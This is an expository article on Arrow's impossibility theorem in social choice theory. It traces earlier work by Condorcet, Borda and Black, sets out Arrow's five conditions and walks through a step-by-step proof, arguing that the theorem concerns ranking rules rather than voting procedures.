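# Arrow's impossibility theorem and why it is not strictly a statement about voting procedures

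## Rankings, majorities and cycles: what was known before Arrow

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach a collective decision from its members' preferences, votes or judgments. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved it as a graduate student, published it in 1951 and received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972. Roughly, he showed that when two or more people rank three or more alternatives, no method of combining their rankings into one collective ranking can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable alone. People often shorten this to "no voting system is perfect", which is somewhat misleading because the theorem is about rankings. It does not deal with ballots, voters who misstate their preferences or the choice of a single winner.

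### Orderings and profiles

Arrow starts from the preference ordering, a ranking of all the alternatives that allows ties and is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two alternatives, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is transitive if a person who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. The alternatives can be candidates, but they can also be tax policies or whole distributions of income. An ordering does not record how strongly a person feels, so a voter who adores A and can barely stand B orders the two the same way as a voter who finds A slightly better.

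A profile lists one preference ordering for each person. Three alternatives allow six orderings without ties, such as ABC (A above B above C), so three people can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different profiles. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes the preference profile, which records what people want, from the ballot profile, which records what they write down. The two match only when everyone votes sincerely.

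### Three things people call a voting system

The phrase "voting system" covers at least three different objects, and much of the argument over Arrow's theorem comes from sliding between them.

A *social welfare function*, in Arrow's sense, is a rule that assigns a collective ordering of all the alternatives to every profile it covers. A hiring committee needs something like this to know whom to approach if its first choice declines the job. A *social choice function* is a rule that assigns one winning alternative to every profile it covers and leaves the others unranked. Both are functions from profiles to results, and neither definition includes voters who might misreport their preferences.

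A *voting procedure* is an actual method of election. It specifies what voters may write on the ballot, how officials count the ballots, and what result follows from the count. Voters have their own aims and may vote tactically, for example by ranking a dangerous rival last even though they think well of him. Arrow proved his theorem about social welfare functions. To judge whether it is also a statement about voting, we have to keep these three objects apart, because applying a result about social welfare functions to either of the others takes further argument.

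### Condorcet's cycle

A majority vote between two alternatives raises few difficulties. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment mathematician and philosopher, proposed extending this method to more candidates by comparing them in pairs. Each voter would rank all the candidates, and vote counters would then determine, for each pair, which candidate most voters had ranked higher.

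Pairwise majority voting can fail to produce a collective ordering, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) shows. Voter 1 ranks three alternatives in the order ABC, voter 2 in the order BCA and voter 3 in the order CAB. Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B by two to one. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C by two to one. A collective ordering must be transitive, so A would also have to beat C. But voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A by two to one, which creates a majority cycle.

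Each of the three voters has consistent preferences. The majority preferences are inconsistent because a different pair of voters forms the majority in each comparison, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. As a result, whoever sets the order of the votes determines the outcome. Suppose the group votes on two alternatives first and then puts the winner against the third. C wins if the first vote is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is A against C.

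The three-voter cycle is a later simplification of Condorcet's own example, which has sixty voters. In Barnett's translation in *The French Connection*, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Condorcet saw voting as a way of finding the right answer, much as a jury tries to, so he took a cycle as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain, not as a fatal problem. When a group had to elect somebody anyway, he advised accepting the majority verdicts one by one, starting with the largest, until they determined a winner. In his example, this keeps B over C and C over A and drops the weakest verdict, A over B, so B wins. His instructions are vague for more than three candidates, and scholars have had to guess what he meant.

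With three voters and three alternatives, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle. In the other 204, one candidate beats every other in head-to-head majority comparisons. Modern writers call this candidate the *Condorcet winner*. The share of possible profiles without one grows quickly with the number of alternatives. For a very large electorate, Miller puts it at about 9 per cent with three alternatives, about half with 11 and about 85 per cent with 50. Electing a Condorcet winner is appealing because no majority prefers any particular rival. In a cycle, whichever candidate is elected, a majority prefers someone else.

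### Three rules, one electorate

The usual voting method in Condorcet's day was plurality, which is still used in British parliamentary elections and most American ones. Each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The ballot does not record what the voter thinks of the other candidates.

Jean-Charles de Borda, an engineer and Condorcet's colleague in the French Academy of Sciences, objected to this. In a memoir that Barnett also translates, he imagined 21 voters, of whom 8 put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first. A wins under plurality, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third. In his remedy, now called the Borda count, voters rank all the candidates, each candidate gets points for its position on each ballot, and the candidate with the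 highest total wins. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, C gets 47, B gets 42 and A gets 37, which reverses the plurality order.

In instant-runoff voting, also called the alternative vote, voters rank the candidates. If no candidate has a majority of first places, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer each of those ballots to the remaining candidate the voter ranked next. They repeat this until somebody has a majority. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way.

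How far apart the three can come is plain from a profile that Miller constructs for 100 voters:

| | 46 voters | 20 voters | 34 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Labour | Liberal | Conservative |
| Second | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal |
| Third | Conservative | Labour | Labour |

Plurality elects Labour with 46 votes. Under instant-runoff the Liberal is eliminated first, the 20 Liberal ballots pass to the Conservative, and the Conservative beats Labour by 54 to 46. The Liberal wins the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, with 120 points to Labour's 92 and the Conservative's 88. The same ballots produce a different winner under each rule. The Liberal is also the Condorcet winner, beating Labour by 54 to 46 and the Conservative by 66 to 34. Under plurality the Liberal is a *spoiler*, a losing candidate whose presence changes which of the others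 wins. Had the Liberal not stood, the Conservative would have beaten Labour.

The Borda count can never produce a cycle, because it ranks candidates by their numerical totals. But it can defeat a majority's first choice, and voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Miller considers an electorate in which 54 voters rank Conservative, Labour, Liberal and 46 rank Labour, Liberal, Conservative. Labour wins the Borda count by 146 to 108, although a majority puts the Conservative first. The 54 can make the Conservative win by falsely ranking Labour last, which cuts Labour's total to 92. The 46 can then respond by falsely ranking the Liberal first, and the Liberal, whom they prefer to the Conservative, wins with 146.

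The example also shows why the three senses of "voting system" matter. As a social welfare function, the Borda count ranks the candidates by their totals; as a social choice function, it selects the one with the highest total. Tactics like those of the 54 and the 46 concern the Borda count as a voting procedure. When critics raised the danger of such tactics, Borda answered that his scheme was "only intended for honest men", according to Suzumura's *Introduction* (2002) to a handbook of social choice. The Academy of Sciences still adopted it for electing members, and kept it until 1800, when a new member, Napoleon Bonaparte, attacked it.

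### Black's way out of the cycle

These results were repeatedly forgotten. The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull had proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus a variant of the Borda count. In the 1870s Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, independently rediscovered much of the theory and circulated it among a few colleagues. The Scottish economist Duncan Black was the next to start afresh. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, Black (1987) recalls that he did not know the subject had a history when he first tried to publish on it in 1947.

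In a 1948 article, Black added a condition under which majorities never cycle. It applies when the alternatives lie along a line that is the same for all voters, as possible school-leaving ages do. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Drawn as a graph, such preferences have one peak, so Black called them *single-peaked*. He proved that if all voters' preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority comparisons give a consistent ranking. The alternative that beats all the others is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when the voters line up in order of their favourite points.

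A committee of three has to set a budget at low, medium or high. The treasurer ranks low first, then medium, then high. The secretary ranks medium first, then high, then low. The chair ranks high first, then medium, then low. Medium beats low with the votes of the secretary and the chair, and it beats high with the votes of the treasurer and the secretary. High beats low by two to one. The group's ranking is therefore medium, high, low, and the secretary, whose favourite is the middle option, gets her first choice.

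Suppose the chair now ranks high first, low second and medium last, because he thinks the job is worth doing properly or hardly at all. His preferences fall as the budget drops from high to medium and then rise again as it drops to low, so they have two peaks. Majorities now prefer low to medium, medium to high, and high to low. The members' rankings are Condorcet's profile, with low, medium and high in place of A, B and C.

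The general argument is short. Let m be the median voter's favourite, and put it against any alternative lower on the line. The median voter prefers m, and so does everyone whose favourite lies at m or above it, since for them the lower alternative is further down the same slope. Together they are more than half the voters. The same reasoning, turned round, deals with any alternative higher on the line, so m is the Condorcet winner. As for cycles, Miller notes that wherever majorities cycle among many alternatives, they also cycle among some three of them. But preferences that are single-peaked over the whole line remain so over any three points on it, so one of the three must beat the other two, and that cannot happen in a cycle. (The argument assumes that no voter is indifferent between two alternatives.)

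Black thought single-peaked preferences were likely in some important practical matters, but not universal. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, quotes his remark that the absence of any motion able to defeat all the others "is by no means exceptional". Black also assumed that committee members vote according to their true preferences. The common line is a strong requirement. A committee may agree on what counts as a larger or smaller budget, but there is no such line when it divides the money among its members. Miller gives the example of dividing ten units among three people. The split 4–4–2 beats 3–3–4 because the first two people gain, 2–5–3 beats 4–4–2 because the last two gain, and 3–3–4 beats 2–5–3 because the first and third gain, which completes the cycle.

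### One rule at a time

Borda, Condorcet, Dodgson and Black each took a particular rule, studied how it behaved, and then recommended it, modified it or looked for the conditions under which it worked. Black kept to this approach to the end. In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees* (1991), he argued that the best procedure selects the option that ranks highest "on average" among the members, and that more than one procedure is acceptable because there is more than one kind of average.

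Work of this sort can show that plurality has one defect and the Borda count another, but it cannot settle whether some rule nobody has thought of yet would avoid them all. The number of possible rules is very large. In *Social Choice Theory*, List counts them by raising the number of possible results to the power of the number of profiles. With three voters, three alternatives and no ties, there are 6 to the power 216 ways of assigning a collective ordering to every profile, a number with 169 digits. Arrow instead wrote down the properties that a rule for combining preferences might be expected to have, and asked which of all the possible rules have them.

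## Arrow's question and his answer, 1948 to 1951

Arrow came to the problem through the theory of the firm, as he recalled in a 1986 conversation published as *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987). As a graduate student at Columbia University in the 1940s, he was trying to redo John Hicks's treatise on economic theory, *Value and Capital*, when one of his teachers, Albert Hart, reminded him that a firm usually has many owners. Owners who thought only of the present would agree, since each would want the largest profit. But investments pay off later, and owners who expect different futures will favour different investments, as Arrow explained in *The Origins of the Impossibility Theorem*.

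Arrow supposed that the owners would decide by a majority of shares. He had studied the logic of relations under the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, so he naturally asked whether "a majority prefers investment A to investment B" was a transitive relation. After a couple of tries he saw that it was not. He assumed that this was well known and found it a nuisance, because it spoiled his theory. Years later he decided that the whole approach had been mistaken, because owners who disagree can sell their shares to the optimists and nobody needs to vote.

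Arrow met the same difficulty again in a lecture Hicks gave in the winter of 1946–47. Hicks proposed calling one person better off than another if both of them would rather have the first person's goods. Arrow asked from the audience whether this relation ought to be transitive, since under Hicks's definition A could be better off than B, B than C, and C than A. Then, at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics in Chicago, he drew voters' preferences over left-wing and right-wing parties on a sheet of paper and worked out the result about single-peaked preferences. About a month later he found Black's article in print.

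### Helmer's question

Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, which did research for the US Air Force. Its staff were applying game theory, the mathematical study of conflict and cooperation, to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each player in a game has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is for that player, and the founders of game theory had derived such functions from the preferences of individual people. Olaf Helmer, a German philosopher at RAND, told Arrow he was bothered that it was unclear what utility could mean for the United States and the Soviet Union, since they were not individuals.

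Arrow answered that economists had already dealt with this. In 1938 the American economist Abram Bergson had introduced a "social welfare function", which assigns each possible state of society a number measuring how good it is for society as a whole. In the version Arrow had read, the number depends on the utilities of the n individuals, W(U₁, …, Uₙ), and the best policy is the one that makes W largest. Helmer suggested that Arrow write this up for the others.

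The formula tells a planner what to maximise once somebody has supplied W, but Helmer wanted to know where a country's W comes from. Arrow replaced each utility function with a preference ordering, because he thought the numbers only represented rankings, and asked how to combine the orderings. He told Kelly that he came to see welfare comparisons as "a series of pairwise votes". He was interested in elections, and voting seemed "the natural language to use". Majority voting was the obvious method, but he already knew that it could lead to cycles. He tried other methods, including the Borda count, which he knew clubs used, though he had not heard of Borda. *How mathematical impossibility changed welfare economics*, a history of the theorem, treats this link between welfare economics and voting as a radical change in the mathematical model.

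Within about a week Arrow had a first impossibility result. It assumed that no single person may settle the ranking of even one pair of alternatives against everybody else. He thought that the result depended entirely on this assumption, and that a rule with different dictators for different pairs would escape it. He tried to construct such a rule to round off the paper, but could not. If the collective ranking must be transitive, a person who decides one pair decides them all. He saw the complete proof a couple of weeks later, one night when he was sleeping badly. Herrade Igersheim of the French research agency CNRS, in an abstract for the University of Lausanne, dates the resulting RAND paper to 26 September 1948.

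### Voting, markets and states of society

The published version, Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, appeared in 1950, a year before his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. It opens with four ways societies make choices. Under dictatorship one person decides, and under convention people follow traditional rules such as a religious code. Capitalist democracies mostly use voting for political decisions and the market for economic ones. Arrow grouped voting and the market together because both combine the tastes of many people, and he asked whether such a method can be as consistent as one person's choices.

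Arrow considered a community's choices consistent if it ranked all the alternatives once and then, whenever only some of them were available, chose the highest-ranked of those. He illustrated Condorcet's cycle with a community that has to choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war. He then turned to the compensation test, a method from economics that involves no voting. The British economist Nicholas Kaldor had proposed preferring state x to state y if, in x, some set of compensation payments could make everybody better off than in y, even if nobody actually makes the payments. Another economist, Tibor Scitovsky, had shown that this test can favour x over y and also y over x. Arrow aimed to show that majority voting and the compensation test suffer from the same general difficulty.

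Arrow's alternatives are therefore much broader than candidates, and he called them social states. A social state is a full description of who has which goods, how much work each person does, what resources go into each kind of production, and how much society spends on collective activities, from city services to "the erection of statues to famous men". People may rank these states by any standard. One person may care only about how rich he is compared with his neighbours, and another about equality. Arrow distinguished *tastes*, which concern a person's own consumption, from *values*, which include that person's views about everyone else's. He wanted a method that takes account of values, whereas the market responds only to tastes.

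Elections are a special case of this scheme in which the alternatives are candidates. But the inputs are what Arrow called "known individual tastes", so his question starts after people's preferences have been found out.

### Why Arrow admitted only orderings

Arrow ruled out the answer that a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham would have given Helmer, which was to measure how much each person gains or loses and add up the results. Harold Hotelling, one of Arrow's teachers at Columbia, had stressed that a theory of consumer choice needs only rankings, because any set of numbers that puts the alternatives in the same order predicts the same choices. If the numbers mean nothing beyond that order, their sums are meaningless. Suppose one person gives a park utility 1 and a road utility 0, while another gives the park 0 and the road 2. The road wins by 2 to 1. Multiplying the first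 person's numbers by ten leaves that person's ranking and choices unchanged, but the park then wins by 10 to 2.

The sum would be meaningful only if we knew how one person's unit of satisfaction compares with another's. In his book, Arrow called a person's utility "a psychic magnitude in his mind" and thought it senseless to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection would stand even if preferences do vary in strength and we could measure how strong they are. We would still not know how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

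Arrow's theorem rests on an assumption that people can reject, and he was open about it. In 1950 he restated the result as a conditional that begins "if we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". He told Kelly that he would like to be a utilitarian but did not know where the utilities were to come from, and that he had no objection to adding them up "if there's something to add". Ballots on which voters give scores or grades reopen the question of interpersonal comparisons, but his original framework did not include them.

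### The social welfare function

Arrow used Bergson's term for a different object. Some notation helps to state it exactly. Let X be the set of alternatives, and number the people 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y if person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y if person i strictly prefers x to y, meaning that x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not. A profile is then a list (R₁, …, Rₙ).

A social welfare function f covers some set of profiles, its *domain*. To each profile in the domain it assigns a collective relation

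R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ),

where x R y means that the group ranks x at least as high as y, and x P y means that it ranks x strictly higher. In Arrow's own definition R is always an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia, like other modern presentations, states this as a separate condition, so that a rule such as majority comparison can be a social welfare function in the loose sense and then fail the condition. The term has this loose sense for the rest of this section.

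Arrow's function f is a rule fixed before anyone knows what the preferences will be. Bergson's W ranks social states for a community whose preferences are given, whereas f has to provide a ranking for each set of preferences the community might have, which makes it more like a constitution than a policy judgment. The rule need not be sensible to fit the definition. A function that gives the same ranking whatever people think also qualifies, and Arrow connected it with the Platonic belief in a social good that exists apart from what people want. His conditions exclude functions of this sort.

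### The five conditions

The list now in general use is the one that Arrow's 1963 edition made standard.

*Unrestricted domain.* The function f is defined for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of orderings of X. With three alternatives there are 13 orderings if we allow ties, so for three people f must handle 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow's reason was that if we choose the rule before we know people's preferences, it has to work for any of them. He accepted that if we know something about those preferences in advance, the rule need only cover the profiles that could occur. For instance, if several selfish people are dividing a pie, we do not need a rule for the case in which one of them wants a smaller slice.

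Collective ordering requires R to be complete and transitive for every profile in the domain. Complete means that for all x and y, either x R y or y R x. Transitive means that for all x, y and z, if x R y and y R z, then x R z. Arrow first defended this condition as what it means for a group to choose rationally. In 1963 he added that transitivity keeps the final choice from depending on the path the group takes to it, as it does when majority preferences form a cycle.

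*Weak Pareto*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y. It is "weak" because it applies only when everybody strictly prefers the same option, so it does not restrict how the group ranks x and y if even one person is indifferent between them. Arrow thought that only somebody who believed in "systematically denying people whatever they want" could dispute it.

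*Non-dictatorship.* There is no person k such that, for every profile in the domain and all x and y, x Pₖ y implies x P y. The word "dictator" is misleading because the definition requires only that the group share all of one person's strict preferences, whether or not that person has any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Zelig, a man without opinions who adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority vote, Zelig always has one ally, so the group always shares his strict preferences. He therefore meets the definition of a dictator, although he leads nobody. The example depends on a restricted domain. Under unrestricted domain, a dictator's strict preferences must prevail even when everybody else holds the opposite view, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

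*Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).* Take any two alternatives x and y and any two profiles (R₁, …, Rₙ) and (R′₁, …, R′ₙ) in the domain. If every person ranks x against y the same way in both profiles, then R and R′ must also rank x against y the same way. In symbols, if x Rᵢ y ⇔ x R′ᵢ y and y Rᵢ x ⇔ y R′ᵢ x for every i, then x R y ⇔ x R′ y and y R x ⇔ y R′ x.

For instance, three people might have the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB in one profile, and BAC, CAB and BCA in another. In both profiles, the first person ranks A above C and the other two rank C above A. A function that meets IIA must therefore give the same collective ranking of A and C in both, regardless of where people place B.

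Arrow defended the condition in 1950 with an example. A community has divided its bread and wine in a way that everybody finds fair, with the wine-lovers getting more wine and less bread than the abstainers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, since people's tastes for things they cannot have should not affect how the available goods are divided. He called this a value judgment, valid "to me at least".

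Arrow also argued that under IIA, comparing x and y amounts to a vote between them, because the collective ranking of the two depends only on who prefers x, who prefers y and who is indifferent. In this general sense, he wrote, "all methods of social choice are of the type of voting". This applies even to a planning office where nobody casts a ballot, provided its method satisfies IIA. The connection with voting follows from IIA, one of the theorem's conditions, so a method that violates IIA need not resemble a series of pairwise votes.

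### The theorem

Suppose that X contains at least three alternatives and that there are finitely many people, at least two. Then no social welfare function meets all five conditions. Equivalently, if a function has unrestricted domain, always produces a collective ordering, and meets weak Pareto and IIA, then one of the people is a dictator.

The theorem requires at least three alternatives because a cycle needs three. With only two, majority comparison, with equal numbers counted as a tie, meets every condition. The theorem is uninteresting for a single person, since weak Pareto makes that person a dictator. With infinitely many people the conditions can all be met, although Arrow told Kelly that the rules this allows go against the spirit of non-dictatorship.

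The theorem concerns how a rule behaves over its whole domain, so a rule violates a condition even if it does so for only one profile out of thousands. This does not imply that a group will usually fail to rank its options. Arrow noted that the paradox "need not occur" under majority voting or the compensation test. How often it does occur depends on the preferences people actually have, which the theorem does not address.

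Arrow himself wrote that if we assume nothing about individual orderings, no method of voting removes the paradox, "neither plurality voting nor any scheme of proportional representation". In the next sentence he said much the same of the market. The remark about plurality is puzzling on its own, because a rule that ranks candidates by their number of first places can never produce a cycle. Plurality does violate IIA, since its ranking of two candidates can change when voters move a third one into first place. The remark therefore holds only if we accept that condition along with the others. People who reduce the theorem to a verdict on voting systems can cite Arrow's remark, but they leave out the conditions on which it rests.

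Arrow wanted to call the result an impossibility theorem, but Tjalling Koopmans, his superior at the Cowles Commission, thought that too pessimistic, so he published it as the "Possibility Theorem". He presented the result in December 1948 to thirty or forty people at a meeting of the Econometric Society. One of them, David McCord Wright, objected that Arrow had left freedom out of the values that social choice should serve.

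### How the first list differed

The 1950 article and the 1951 book also have five conditions, but not the same five. Collective ordering is part of the definition of the social welfare function rather than a separate condition, and Arrow had two conditions in place of weak Pareto. *Positive association* requires that if the group prefers x to y, it still does after x rises or stays put in everybody's ordering, with no other change. *Citizens' sovereignty* requires that the function not be "imposed", meaning that for every pair x and y, some set of individual orderings makes the group prefer y to x.

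Together with IIA, citizens' sovereignty and positive association imply weak Pareto. Take any x and y. By citizens' sovereignty, the group prefers x to y in some profile. Move x to the top of everybody's ordering without reordering the other alternatives. By positive association the group still prefers x to y, and now so does every individual. By IIA the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two, so the group must prefer x to y in every profile in which everybody does. Weak Pareto is therefore the simpler assumption, and Arrow adopted it in 1963.

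His first domain condition was also weaker. He did not ask for every logically possible profile, only that there be three alternatives that people might rank in any way. He wanted the theorem to apply to the economics of his day, in which each person cares only about his or her own consumption. Suppose two selfish people share ten units each of two goods. The first person can have 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second person gets the rest. Between any two of these distributions, each person gains some of one good and loses some of the other. Selfishness therefore does not settle how either of them ranks the three, and any pair of orderings is possible. With a single good the difficulty disappears, because a selfish person can rank the distributions in only one way, by the size of his or her share. (The weaker domain condition turned out to contain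 an error, which came to light in 1957.)

### Majority comparison and the Borda count

Majority comparison, a familiar rule, shows how the conditions work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* defines it as follows: x R y if and only if at least as many people find x at least as good as y as find y at least as good as x. We can apply this rule to any profile, so the domain is unrestricted. If everybody strictly prefers x to y, then x wins, so weak Pareto holds. Nobody is a dictator, since anyone can be outnumbered or, in a group of two, held to a tie. The comparison of x and y depends only on people's preferences between them, so IIA holds.

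Collective ordering is the condition that fails, as Condorcet's cycle shows. It can fail with only two people. If one ranks CAB and the other BCA, then A ties with B and B ties with C. Transitivity would then require A to be at least as good as C, but both people prefer C to A.

The Borda count has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its point totals always yield an ordering, it covers every profile (tied alternatives can share the points), it satisfies unanimity, and it has no dictator. But it violates IIA. For example, suppose three voters rank four alternatives, with 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. In the second profile, the only change is that voter 1 moves B from second place to last.

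| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | ABCD | BACD | BACD | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 |
| Second profile | ACDB | BACD | BACD | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

B leads A by 11 to 10 in the first profile, and A leads B by 10 to 9 in the second. In both profiles, voter 1 prefers A to B and the other two voters prefer B to A. The collective ranking of A and B has reversed because voter 1 ranks B differently against C and D, and IIA does not allow it to depend on that.

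Whether this is a defect depends on how we interpret the positions. A defender of the Borda count can argue that voter 1's preference for A over B is probably stronger in the second profile, where two other alternatives lie between them, and that the group should take account of this. Arrow thought that such reasoning brings back comparisons of preference strength between people, using the other alternatives to measure it. He wrote that unrestricted domain and IIA together exclude such comparisons, both by direct measurement and by "comparison with other alternative social states".

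The theorem needs all five conditions, since for each one there is a rule that fails only that condition. Majority comparison fails only collective ordering, and the Borda count fails only IIA. A rule that copies the first person's ordering fails only non-dictatorship, and a rule that always gives the same ranking, whatever people prefer, fails only weak Pareto. Majority comparison with an odd number of voters, restricted to single-peaked profiles along one line, fails only unrestricted domain.

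Anyone who wants a rule therefore has to give something up, and in 1950 Arrow gave up the unrestricted domain. He kept IIA and the ban on comparing utilities, and concluded that a society can form collective judgments only if its members' values are not purely individualistic and are similar enough to avoid the bad profiles. He later became less sure about IIA. He told Kelly that it had seemed very natural to him in 1948 and that he "might have been more disturbed" had he realised how much depended on it. When Kelly asked which open problem in social choice he would most like to see solved, Arrow named a weaker version of IIA. He did not want the ranking of two alternatives to depend on people's entire orderings, but he no longer wanted to forbid every argument that compares two alternatives by way of a third. He hoped that such a condition would allow some acceptable rule.

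## The proof, its error and its repair, 1951 to 1963

The proof of Arrow's theorem needs little beyond the definition of an ordering, so a patient reader can check it by hand. In his 1950 article, Arrow illustrated the idea with two people, neither of whom can override the other, so that two alternatives tie whenever the people disagree about them. One person ranks three alternatives xyz and the other ranks them zxy. Both prefer x to y, so the collective ordering puts x above y. They disagree about y and z, which therefore tie, so x must be above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so those two must tie as well, and no ordering can both tie them and put x above z.

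The contradiction disappears if one of them can win a disagreement. The general proof starts with the hard part, which is to show that a person who wins on one pair of alternatives wins on all of them. The version below is close to the one in *Arrow's impossibility result*, a textbook chapter that follows Arrow's 1963 edition and a 1970 book by the economist Amartya Sen.

Let f be a social welfare function that has unrestricted domain, always produces an ordering, and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people. We have to show that f has a dictator.

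The proof relies mainly on two definitions. A group G is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ordering puts x above y whenever every member of G prefers x to y, whatever the others prefer. A group G *prevails* for x over y if the collective ordering puts x above y whenever every member of G prefers x to y and everybody outside G prefers y to x. A decisive group always prevails. The converse is not obvious, because a perverse rule might let a group win when everybody else opposes it but lose when some of those opponents switch to its side.

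### Step 1: from one pair to every pair

Suppose G prevails for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Consider a profile in which the members of G rank x first, y second and z third. Everyone else ranks y above both x and z, which they may order in any way. Any further alternatives can go at the bottom. Unrestricted domain guarantees that f covers this profile.

The members of G prefer x to y and everybody else prefers y to x. G prevails, so x is above y in the collective ranking. Everybody prefers y to z, so weak Pareto puts y above z. By transitivity, x is above z.

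Now take any other profile in which the members of G prefer x to z. The outsiders in our profile could order x and z as they liked, so we can let them order the two as they do in the other profile. By IIA, the collective ranking of x and z is then the same in both profiles, with x above z. So G is decisive for x over z.

A symmetric argument replaces x instead of y. The members of G rank z first, x second and y third, while everyone else ranks x third and orders y and z in any way. Weak Pareto puts z above x, G's power puts x above y, and transitivity puts z above y. By IIA again, the result holds in every profile in which the members of G prefer z to y, so G is decisive for z over y.

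A group G that prevails for one pair is therefore decisive for any pair formed by replacing one of the two alternatives with a third. By repeating the replacement, we can reach every other pair in at most three steps. For example, we get from x over y to y over x by going through z over y and then z over x. Going from x over y to x over z and back shows that G is also decisive for the original pair.

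Suppose a family's rule for ranking holidays meets Arrow's conditions, and the youngest child can get Rome ranked above Paris when everyone else prefers Paris. Then the same child also decides between Oslo and Lisbon. The textbook chapter calls this a contagion property.

### Step 2: from a group to a smaller group

Let G be decisive for every pair and have at least two members. Split it into two nonempty parts, G1 and G2, and consider the following profile.

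| | Ranking | y or z? | x or z? | x or y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | xyz | y | x | x |
| G2 | yzx | y | z | y |
| Everyone else | zxy | z | z | x |

All the members of G prefer y to z, so the collective ordering puts y above z. It must also rank x against z.

Suppose it puts x above z. Only the members of G1 prefer x to z, and everybody else prefers z to x. By IIA, x is above z in every profile where people divide this way over x and z, so G1 prevails for x over z. By Step 1, G1 is decisive for every pair.

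If the collective ordering does not put x above z, then by completeness it ranks z at least as high as x. It also ranks y above z, so by transitivity it ranks y above x. Only the members of G2 prefer y to x, so IIA implies that G2 prevails for y over x, and by Step 1 G2 is decisive for every pair.

### Step 3: from a group to one person

By weak Pareto, the group of all the people is decisive for every pair of alternatives. We split this group in two, keep a part that is decisive, and repeat. The group shrinks each time but never becomes empty, so with finitely many people the process ends with one person who is decisive for every pair. Whenever that person strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does society, which is Arrow's definition of a dictator. Who the dictator is depends on f. If we split as evenly as possible, a population of a thousand comes down to one person in at most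 ten rounds.

This last step fails for an infinite population. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the groups "everyone from person 1 on", "everyone from person 2 on" and so forth can all be decisive, each lying inside the one before, although nobody belongs to all of them. Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow’s general possibility theorem*, credits the American mathematician Julian Blau with discovering that Arrow's conditions are compatible when the population is infinite. Arrow told Kelly that the examples he knew of were not rules anybody could construct, because their inventors had only proved that they exist.

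### No ballots, no counting, no winner

The proof starts from people's orderings, however they were obtained, and involves no ballots or vote counting. The number of people matters only in Step 3, which needs it to be finite, and a group never gains an advantage from being larger than its opponents. Honesty is not an issue because nobody reports anything. When we apply IIA to two profiles, we compare what f assigns to two possible sets of preferences, and no voter changes a vote. No step selects a winner, and the conclusion applies to alternatives at the bottom of the ranking as much as to those at the top.

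A voting procedure can still fall under the theorem. If officials collect ranked ballots and publish a complete ranking of the candidates, their counting method is a function from lists of orderings to results, and the proof applies to it. The method must then either violate one of the conditions or always follow the strict preferences on one particular ballot. The proof does not address whether voters had reasons to submit rankings that differ from their real preferences.

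### Where the proof stops without each condition

The proof derives a dictator from the other conditions, so it does not use non-dictatorship as a premise. Dropping any of those other conditions breaks the argument at an identifiable step.

Majority comparison shows why the proof needs a collective ordering. With three voters, any two are decisive for every pair of alternatives. If we split voters 1 and 2 as in Step 2, the three voters rank xyz, yzx and zxy, which is Condorcet's profile. As the proof requires, y beats z. Since z also beats x, transitivity would put y above x and make voter 2 decisive. But x beats y, so neither voter is decisive alone, and the proof cannot reduce the decisive group below two people.

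Suppose the collective preference need not be an ordering, and only "strictly above" must be transitive. Ties then need not be transitive. Step 1 still works, because it uses only chains of strict preferences. Step 2 fails, because its second case passes through a possible tie between z and x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the remaining rules all have a group of oligarchs. The collective preference follows the oligarchs when they all strictly prefer the same alternative, and any one of them can block a collective preference that goes against his or her own. If everybody is an oligarch, the group ranks x above y only when nobody prefers y to x, so there are a great many ties. Weakening the requirement this way does not seem to gain much.

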